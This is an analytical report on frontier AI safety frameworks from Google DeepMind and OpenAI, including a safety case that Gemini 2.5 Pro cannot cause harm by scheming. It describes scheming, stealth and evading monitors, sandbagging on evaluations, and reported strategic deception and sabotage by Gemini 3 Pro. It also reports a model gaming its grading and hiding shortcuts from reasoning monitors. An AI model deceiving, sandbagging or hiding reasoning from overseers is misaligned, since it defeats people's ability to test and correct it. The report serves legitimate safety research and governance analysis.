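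The changes in wording since then probably matter less. "Minimised to an appropriate level" never clearly required making a risk as small as possible, which could demand much more than reducing it to an acceptable level. The company's announcement of version 2.0 also already used "acceptable".

### What the safety case leaves out

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case only after the company concludes that a model has reached a CCL. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 treat the risk from any other model as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Whether a model has reached a CCL is often the hardest judgement, but the framework does not require a safety case to support a conclusion that it has not.

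If a model crosses an "alert threshold" set slightly below a critical capability level (CCL), Google DeepMind examines it more closely and writes a response plan. But the company has no general rule that a model counts as having reached a CCL when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was below a capability threshold, and Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards because Anthropic could not yet show this.

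The safety case procedure covers only what Google calls deployment mitigations, such as filters and monitoring. Google handles theft of a model's weights separately, by recommending a level of security for each CCL. The division is awkward because a thief with the weights can remove many of the safeguards that the safety case relies on. Google can also go ahead with a model whose security is below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

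In versions 3.0 and 3.1, a company decision about security applies to both further development and deployment, but the safety case is not a condition of further development. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised to pause development or take other steps if protections were not ready. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may" involve a pause, and the later versions do not mention one.

### Use inside the company

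Powerful models can do harm before public release, especially if they help build their successors. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind treated automated AI research as a kind of misuse. A model that greatly accelerated AI research needed an approved safety case before general release, but the company's own researchers could use it without one.

Version 3.0 extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach an ML R&D CCL. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that such models could be misused and might also act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into their own research.

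This review is formally as binding as the one for public release. Google DeepMind covers both in a single sentence, which allows neither deployment until the governance function finds the safety case adequate. In practice, the internal requirement is much easier to miss, because the company commits to a full assessment of a new model only before its first external deployment. It has no equivalent deadline for internal use, though it says it assesses risk at various points during development. Staff could therefore be using a model widely before anyone has determined that it needs a safety case.

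The definition of one CCL makes this worse. Since version 3.0, a model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Version 2.0 had said "can or has been used", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The newer definition almost rules out a review before deployment, because a model has to produce the acceleration before it meets the definition. The review of its internal use would therefore come after much of that use had taken place. An alert threshold could give earlier warning, and the CCL for full automation still depends on what a model *can* do.

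In version 3.1, Google replaced "large-scale" internal use with "high-risk" internal use, which it defines as uses that could enable severe threats, such as building the company's security systems or automating ML R&D. This is a better test because a few engineers who let a model rewrite security software may create more danger than thousands of employees who use it to summarise email. However, Google still decides which uses are high-risk, and outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside the company.

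None of this applies to models that reach only a misuse CCL. Google can use a model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities internally without a safety case. It argues that background checks and limits on access already deal with the risk of misuse by staff.

### Misuse, automated research and misalignment

For misuse, the safety case has to show that release will not increase the likelihood of harm by an unacceptable amount. Google DeepMind lists factors that the argument could consider:

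- how well the safeguards work;
- how likely people are to misuse the model or get around the safeguards, and what would follow;
- how widely the company will deploy the model;
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them;
- how often similar incidents have happened, and how severe they were.

Google measures a misuse CCL against a world without generative AI, but a safety case can measure the effect of release against the models people already have. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without generative AI. A competitor's public model raises the number to 130. Google's new model would also raise it to 130 by itself, and with both available there would be 132. Compared with a world without generative AI, the new model adds 30 attacks a year, which may be enough to reach the CCL, but releasing it adds only two to the 130 that already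 happen.

Two is a fair estimate of how many attacks that release would add, but this reasoning leaves no one responsible for the 32. Google's framework has no extra check on it comparable to the vote Anthropic gives its Board and trust.

The factors for automated research do not include the comparison with other models. Here the argument has to cover internal and external use and treat the model as a possible adversary. For example, tests might show that neither outside attackers nor the model itself could get around the safeguards. The company can also use evidence about the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave when it has the chance to do harm.

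Google DeepMind has changed its position most on misalignment. In version 2.0 it described two possible safety cases. The first was that a model could not substantially undermine human control. The second was that automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning would catch any attempt to do so, and it would rely on a "control evaluation", in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. The argument had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine human control. If neither argument worked, the model had reached a higher threshold, for which the company had no solution yet.

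This was a demanding standard, but Google DeepMind called the approach exploratory and did not make it a condition of release. In version 3.0 it removed the two safety cases, described the whole misalignment section as "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. But it included misalignment among the risks that a safety case on automated research should consider.

Version 3.1 began requiring Google to act when a model reaches the lower misalignment threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further protection, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty therefore counts against the model, unlike in the CCLs for misuse. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is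 unacceptable.

But this assessment does not have to include a safety case, and Google can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the harmful propensities. That is a trust argument, which version 2.0 had ruled out. Google also dropped the higher threshold, which covered models that monitoring cannot handle. Version 3.1 is therefore firmer than version 3.0 about when Google has to act, but it requires a weaker argument than Google had sketched a year earlier.

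### What else version 3.1 changed

The misalignment threshold is one of two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a new tier for risks that are "significant" but not "severe". The other concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It covers help to people with low to medium resources, as the CBRN CCL does, but for attacks that do less harm. A model that reaches a TCL needs a residual risk assessment, which Google's reviewers have to approve before external release. A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case.

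Google does not define "significant" or "severe". If a model would help a small group carry out a chemical attack that killed fifty people, the choice between the two words would determine whether Google had to write a safety case.

It is also unclear what the safety case adds. In version 3.0, the assessment of the safeguards took the form of a safety case. Now the safety case supplements the residual risk assessment, and the glossary suggests that both could rest on much the same considerations: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company deploys the model, what other models offer and what has gone wrong before. The reviewers still have to be satisfied, so the change may be mostly in name. But a safety case that only supplements another assessment could easily become a formality.

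Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted six changes in version 3.1 and described three as editorial: the glossary, the governance section and the added detail on risk management. But some of that detail affects when Google must reassess a model. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment if an updated model had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids repeating work when a model gets better at something harmless, but staff now have to predict the result of an assessment to decide whether to do one.

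Google can also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. The governance function must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. If that threshold is a CCL, the decision can involve a safety case.

The company also raised its recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs to what it calls Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups to RAND's Level 2. The measures may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data. By contrast, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

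### Who decides

Google DeepMind does not say who writes its safety cases, and it has said less over time about who reviews them. Only version 2.0 of its framework names any review bodies. When a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would go for approval to bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and/or the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

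These councils may have reviewed safety cases too, but version 2.0 identifies the reviewer only as "the appropriate corporate governance body". Since version 3.0 the reviewer has been a "governance function", which could be a council, a department or a single executive. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems, but does not name any of the bodies.

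None of the four versions identifies the members of a reviewing body or explains how it votes. Readers cannot tell whether the members also run the products under review, whether a senior executive can overrule them, or whether anyone from outside Google takes part. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, so the public knows whom to hold responsible, though two executives may not be an ideal check on a company's ambitions.

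DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation handling public policy and lobbying. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the team had any part in approving safety cases, or whether the move affected the people who do.

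*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team writing in a personal capacity, calls the governance section "thin" and points out that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the undefined line between significant and severe harm, and the lack of detail on how Google would test for the misalignment threshold, which the author considers arguably the most important one to get right. The author still thinks version 3.1 is an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security.

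The same commentary finds that outside accountability is limited. Google says it involves external experts "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by contrast, has set conditions under which an outside organisation must review its Risk Reports. Google's commitment to inform governments is also narrow. If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. This commitment does not cover risks that Google believes it has mitigated, even if it is wrong.

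Google's framework partly answers these complaints. The company says that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective, and that protections should be proportionate and balance safety with innovation. That is a reasonable defence of flexible standards, but it does not explain why the company cannot name the people who apply them. If anything, subjective judgements make it more important to know who makes them. Tom Lue, who was Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance when version 2.0 came out, set a higher standard. He told Semafor (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025) that, as a developer at the forefront of AI's capabilities, "we have to be at the forefront on the responsibility safety side".

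Google publishes more than the framework requires. On its policy page, Google DeepMind directs readers to safety reports with test results and plans for reducing risk, and to shorter model cards. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments against the CCLs and TCLs and sections on independent testing. But the framework does not commit the company to publishing a safety case, or even to announcing whether its reviewers have approved one.

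## Google DeepMind's published reports and its safety case on scheming

The Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models came close to some of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), but the company judged that they did not reach them. Its framework therefore did not require a safety case for these models. The company has published one full safety argument, in a separate research paper in May 2025. The paper argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which Google defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives".

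### How close the Gemini models came

| Model | Alert thresholds reached | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Below the cybersecurity CCL |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cybersecurity and CBRN weapons | Below both CCLs, though Google could not at first rule out the CBRN one |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Below every CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Below the cybersecurity CCL |

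Google's reporting became more detailed over this period. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, so people could use the preview before they could read the report. By November, Google was publishing a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), assessing a new model against the framework.

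The closest case was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, described in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025). Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CBRN level, but decided after more analysis that it had not. Google says that when it cannot rule this out, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections accordingly. It is unclear whether a model with that label also needs a safety case.

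Gemini 3 Pro was then found to be below the CBRN alert threshold, although it was not clearly weaker at biology than Deep Think. It did notably better on a benchmark about cloning experiments and about as well on one about troubleshooting virology work. The different result was at least partly due to a change in the threshold. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the most critical threats, and it now assessed more directly how much extra harm a model would cause in the world. This is the right thing to assess, but it depends on judgements about attackers, and Google calls its estimates of harm in this area "highly uncertain". Outsiders would also find it much harder to check such an estimate than to rerun a benchmark.

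In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older tests, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This left the older tests little room to measure further improvement, so Google relied on 13 new challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. The model solved none of them. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed test attempts described earlier, this rules out only a success rate above about 21% on similar challenges. Google described the results as preliminary. Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro was above the alert threshold and below the CCL, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policy documents.

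Google's reasoning on automated research was weaker. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold on five research engineering tasks, and Google concluded that the model could not yet substantially speed up AI progress. Google argued that the tasks cover only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that does badly even on those is unlikely to speed up research as a whole. METR later objected to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that a model can speed up research without replacing researchers, and the same objection could be made to Google's argument.

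In October 2026, Google grouped automated research and misalignment under the heading "Loss of Control" for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. This suggests that the model was below the acceleration CCL. The company also used about three pages to set out the key assumptions behind its overall assessment of loss-of-control risk. Of everything in Google's release documents, that assessment is probably the closest to a safety case, because it combines findings, a stated scope and assumptions that a reader can dispute.

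### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published the safety case on scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They considered a model used inside the company and made an inability argument with two branches.

- *A model needs two abilities to do severe harm by scheming.* One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The other is stealth, the ability to act against its developer's intentions without anyone noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans.
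- *Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.* The evidence for this was the model's performance on a set of tests.

If *H* stands for severe harm through scheming, *A* for situational awareness and *S* for stealth, the argument is:

*H* → (*A* ∧ *S*)

¬*A* ∨ ¬*S*

therefore ¬*H*

The logic is valid, so any fault has to be in one of the two premises.

For the first premise, the company considered how a scheming model could do harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It also compared the model with the company's own employees. Ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as good as those people at avoiding notice to do the same.

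The second premise depended on eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. The awareness tests measure how well a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting. In one, it has to notice that its configuration is limiting its work. The stealth tests measure whether a model can pursue a goal without raising suspicion. In one, it acts as a customer support agent, and a separate system occasionally checks whether it is following the rules.

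Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have the abilities it would need to scheme. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, and had performed broadly similarly to the Gemini 2.5 models. Google mentioned five stealth tests in one part of this report and four in another.

### From failed tests to inability

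The second premise is about what a model cannot do in real use, but the evidence for it comes from tests. The developer therefore has to show that the tests measure the right abilities, that the model reliably fails them, and that a model that fails them would also fail in deployment. This last claim is easiest to defend if the tests are simpler than real sabotage, and harder to defend if the deployed model has tools, memory or time that it did not have in the tests.

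The two-part structure gives the argument some protection against errors, because a model that lacks either ability cannot scheme successfully. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed situational awareness and a 5% chance that they missed stealth. If these errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.5%. But if one cause could produce both errors, the chance could be as high as 5%.

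Sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly on a test, would be such a cause. It would be a particular problem for this argument, because a model that recognised a test and failed it on purpose would have the awareness that the test did not detect.

Google also does not tie these tests to explicit criteria for accepting the risk, because it considers the research too new. That is understandable, but readers cannot tell whether the conclusion would change if a model solved two of the four stealth tests, or six of the eleven awareness tests. Without such criteria, the company could keep finding that each new score was still low enough.

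### The outside review and its method

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) judged the case by the standards of safety engineering, using Assurance 2.0. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this method for systems whose failure could be very harmful. Its aim is "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

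Reviewers using this method break a case down into claims, arguments and evidence, and look for "defeaters", or specific reasons a step might be wrong. The developer has to resolve each defeater or explicitly accept the risk it leaves. Reviewers also examine the "theories" behind an argument, such as the theory that severe harm requires both awareness and stealth.

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four months of one person's time. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe, in order to counter the confirmation bias of people defending their own work. The main steps were:

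1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it.
2. The team checked the scope and logic of the case and made its own model of the system.
3. It brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them in detail.
4. It weighed the test results and looked for counterexamples to the main claims.
5. It wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

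Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the project's end. The reviewers otherwise worked from public material.

### What the reviewers objected to

Many of Barrett and colleagues' objections were about scope. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or had meant it only as research. They found no definition of "severe harm", so they defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also did not know whether the case covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.

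"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use by some teams at Google DeepMind, or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A sabotaged change to one of those products could affect billions of people. The reviewers therefore thought the case might need very strong evidence, but that nobody could say how strong without knowing where the company would use the model.

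They also disputed the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in damage in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases people with privileged access caused the harm by mistake, without needing stealth, and the usual controls did not prevent it.

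Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, so CrowdStrike is the better counterexample. It seriously weakens the first premise, even though both incidents were accidents and the case is about deliberate sabotage. If a harmful change can get through ordinary checks by accident, a model may not need the stealth of the most skilled humans to get one through on purpose.

The sources cited for the other half of that premise also gave it too little support. According to Barrett and colleagues, those sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model needs a "basic" level of it before it can do severe harm.

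The reviewers accepted more of the test evidence. They thought the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked strong stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

The reviewers made these judgements by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. Failure is then 19 times as likely for the model without the ability, so someone who was 50% confident that the ability is missing would become 95% confident after seeing a failure. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the tests differ from real work or because it sandbags, the ratio is only 1.9 and confidence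 rises to about 66%. The reviewers did not publish their own numbers because they thought the inputs would be too subjective.

The reviewers grouped other problems into three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that the tests were too narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent than one would expect from their number, and that nothing ruled out sandbagging. In the second, they questioned the comparison with human employees. AI systems work faster and in larger numbers, can produce more output than people can review, and can all make the same error if they are copies of one model. People checking the output may also trust it too readily or stop paying attention to alerts.

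The third counter-case was that tests of a finished product are never enough for a system that could do severe harm. Regulators and engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also look at how an organisation designs, builds and runs the product. The scheming case contained no equivalent evidence, partly because it was a short argument about one model, so readers had to take the quality of the surrounding work on trust.

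The reviewers also described how a model too weak to cause a disaster could still damage the company's safety systems, either through misaligned behaviour or because staff came to rely on it too much. A stronger successor could then exploit the resulting weaknesses. An inability argument about a single model can easily miss this route to harm.

### The recommendations, and the limits of the review

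Most of the recommendations concern information that a developer should supply from the start. Barrett and colleagues want each case to identify the decision it supports, define the harm, describe the system and its setting, and explain how long the argument will remain valid. They also want developers to rate their confidence in the top claim, or at least point out the weakest parts of the case. They recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, to avoid adopting its assumptions.

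The paper favours open publication. It recommends that developers who have to withhold evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it. It also recommends that the organisation itself be the author of a safety case and take responsibility for it. Google DeepMind's case came out under its researchers' names, which may be one reason its status was hard to determine.

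The review team had no access to internal documents, so it could not distinguish work the company had not done from work it had not published. The team applied the standard for a deployment decision to something that may have been a research exercise, which makes some objections look harsher than they should. Some members had not worked on safety cases before. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, so its favourable verdict on that method is not independent.

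The team left some of its early doubts undeveloped. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability could be partial. Another was that the case might really be a control argument, because it depends on human oversight.

Barrett and colleagues nevertheless praised the case for its clear structure and for discussing some reasons its argument might fail. They thought its shortcomings reflected the state of the field more than anything unique to Google DeepMind. They could review the case only because the company had published an argument specific enough to criticise.

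### Whether the argument holds for the 2026 models

Google DeepMind expected its argument to hold "into the near future", but did not name a date or event after which it would no longer apply. The reviewers pointed out that AI developers are trying to improve many of the abilities involved in scheming, because a model that understands its situation and can plan is more useful. The argument should therefore get weaker with ordinary commercial progress, even if nobody trains a model to scheme.

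By Google's account, the argument still held after one new generation of models. It was also more important by then, because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The argument may have begun as research, but Google was now using it in a release document to discount a worrying result. Google could not easily have argued instead that the model was trustworthy, since the testers had seen it deceive.

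Other outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. They judged that it probably could not cause a catastrophe by itself through such sabotage. Their tests differed from Google's and support its conclusion, but an argument based on inability will weaken if models keep improving at sabotage.

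Gemini 3 Pro's 2025 scores cannot show that Gemini 4 lacks the same abilities. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the new misalignment threshold, described measures to monitor and control AI systems, and carried out an alignment assessment that covered cheating and overreach. Google DeepMind would have had less need for the control measures and the alignment assessment if it could still argue from inability alone. In its section on CBRN weapons, it also considered whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them, which addresses one of the reviewers' main complaints, at least in that area.

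*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test results are useful evidence that the model can be trusted not to sabotage monitoring. The 2025 argument, however, requires evidence that the model would fail if it tried, which these tests do not provide.

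Dragan and Popa also described a training run in which Google had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The incident matters for any argument that relies on people reading that reasoning. A year earlier, Google had found that 99.98% of the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts it checked appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. Those figures suggest that people can follow the reasoning, but a model could score well on both measures while leaving out a shortcut it had taken.

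## OpenAI: from the scorecard to Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI changed its method between the two published versions of its Preparedness Framework. In December 2023 it planned to grade its models' risks on a scorecard and to use the grades to limit which models it could deploy or develop further. In April 2025 it replaced the scorecard with two written reports, one on what a model can do and one on the safeguards around it.

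### The scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included self-replication and automated AI research. OpenAI would grade a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN weapons, the risk was medium if the model gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, high if it did so for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and critical if it did so for anyone at all. The risk could also be high or critical if the model helped experts develop new threats.

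Each category got two grades, one for the model without safeguards and one for the model with them, based on the same tests. The tests without safeguards would include versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. OpenAI promised to run these tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

| Grade in any category | What OpenAI had to do |
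|---|---|
| High before safeguards | Strengthen security against theft of the model |
| High after safeguards | Hold back deployment until safeguards lowered the grade to medium |
| Critical before safeguards | Also get dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-risk tasks on its own |
| Critical after safeguards | Stop development, except work that improved safety, until the grade fell to high |

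These limits were clear, but the grade after safeguards was a poor measure of risk. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions without safeguards and only two with them. A jailbreak that someone could find in an afternoon might bring the number back to nearly 80, so the low score could understate the risk. OpenAI told its testers to look for the worst known case, but the grade did not measure how much effort defeating the safeguards would take. In version 2, OpenAI called the approach "flawed" and said it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly.

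The Preparedness team ran the tests, updated the scorecard and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI Leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO chose) and the Board. If the team wanted to change a grade, it submitted its evidence to the SAG. The SAG's chair passed the submission to Leadership with suggested next steps. Leadership made the decision, which the Board could reverse.

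### High and Critical in version 2

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades and turned the other two, High and Critical, into capability thresholds. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

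| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
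| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and chose to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. The measurability requirement is a little worrying, since a danger that nobody can measure yet could still be severe.

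OpenAI put some of these harder risks, including self-replication, into Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. In the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with little instruction counted as critical, so OpenAI could not have developed it further without enough safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI's listed response to such an ability is to start tracking it.

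Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

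OpenAI can deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn contrasted this with the old promise not to release anything above medium. The difference is smaller than that contrast suggests, because the beta already let OpenAI release a model rated high before safeguards if it was rated medium after them. But OpenAI did replace the rating after safeguards with a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough.

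A High model also needs protection against theft while OpenAI is developing it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the threshold table requires only the security controls, even though a model that speeds up research could do much of its harm inside the company.

Version 2 requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. OpenAI had not decided what those should be, so under the framework it must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still using version 2 when it designated its first Critical model in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

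### What the two reports contain

The Capabilities Report starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". For each test, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best available tools. The report contains the results and anything that should affect how the SAG interprets them.

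The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside testers. If the automated scores fall below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may skip the deep dive.

OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a careful SAG has a good reason to investigate further. But version 2 has no general rule that unclear evidence counts as crossing a threshold. The closest provision concerns sandbagging, where one possible response is to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real score.

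Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Version 2 mentions this kind of testing only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights could fine-tune them too, so the tests now depend more on the company's security. Overall, Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

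OpenAI has to apply the process to every frontier model it plans to release and to agents that represent a substantial advance, even if only its own staff use them. It also has to reconsider an existing model if a change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

If a model crosses a threshold, staff identify the plausible ways it could cause severe harm in the proposed deployment. They choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure them and set a level of effectiveness to aim for. The Safeguards Report should then include:

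- each route to severe harm, matched with the safeguards and security controls that address it;
- details about how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the residual risk;
- any notable limitations of the information.

The target level of effectiveness may be the most useful part of this process, because it could stop staff from deciding after the tests that whatever they achieved was enough. However, OpenAI does not list the target among the report's required contents, so the SAG might see how well a safeguard performed without seeing how well it was meant to perform.

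The SAG's listed options at this point are to recommend deployment, request more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. It should try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The beta had similar wording but also said that a pause might be necessary as a last resort. Version 2 doesn't mention a pause, though demanding safeguards that do not yet exist would have much the same effect as one.

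### Claims and ways to test them

The safeguards appendix is the part of version 2 that most resembles a safety case. It lists eight claims that OpenAI could make, three about malicious users and five about a misaligned model, with possible tests for each.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| *Robustness:* users cannot get the dangerous help | Red-teamers try to get it, and OpenAI records their success for the resources they used |
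| *Usage monitoring:* OpenAI catches misuse before it does too much harm | Red-teamers attack each monitoring system, and OpenAI times its repair of known jailbreaks |
| *Trust-based access:* the people with access will not misuse it | OpenAI gives access to wider groups in stages and watches for abuse |
| *Lack of autonomous capability:* the model cannot do the harm by itself | Tests of long, independent tasks |
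| *Value alignment:* the model avoids harm even without instructions | Red-teamers build situations that tempt it to misbehave, and staff review its record in use |
| *Instruction alignment:* the model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| *System oversight:* people and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Red-teamers train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and try to get past the monitors |
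| *System architecture:* the model lacks the access it would need | Tests of whether the model can escape from deliberately weakened controls |

For misuse and for misalignment, OpenAI can show that it has sufficiently minimised the risk by establishing that one or more of these claims deals with every plausible known route to severe harm. If *V* is the set of known routes and *C* the set of claims, the argument has the form:

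for every *v* in *V*, some *c* in *C* holds and sufficiently addresses *v*

This lets staff build an argument from separate pieces of evidence. Its main weakness is that the argument covers only "known" routes, not those that nobody has thought of. OpenAI requires the SAG to review and approve the threat models, which should help, but does not ask staff to argue that the list of routes is complete.

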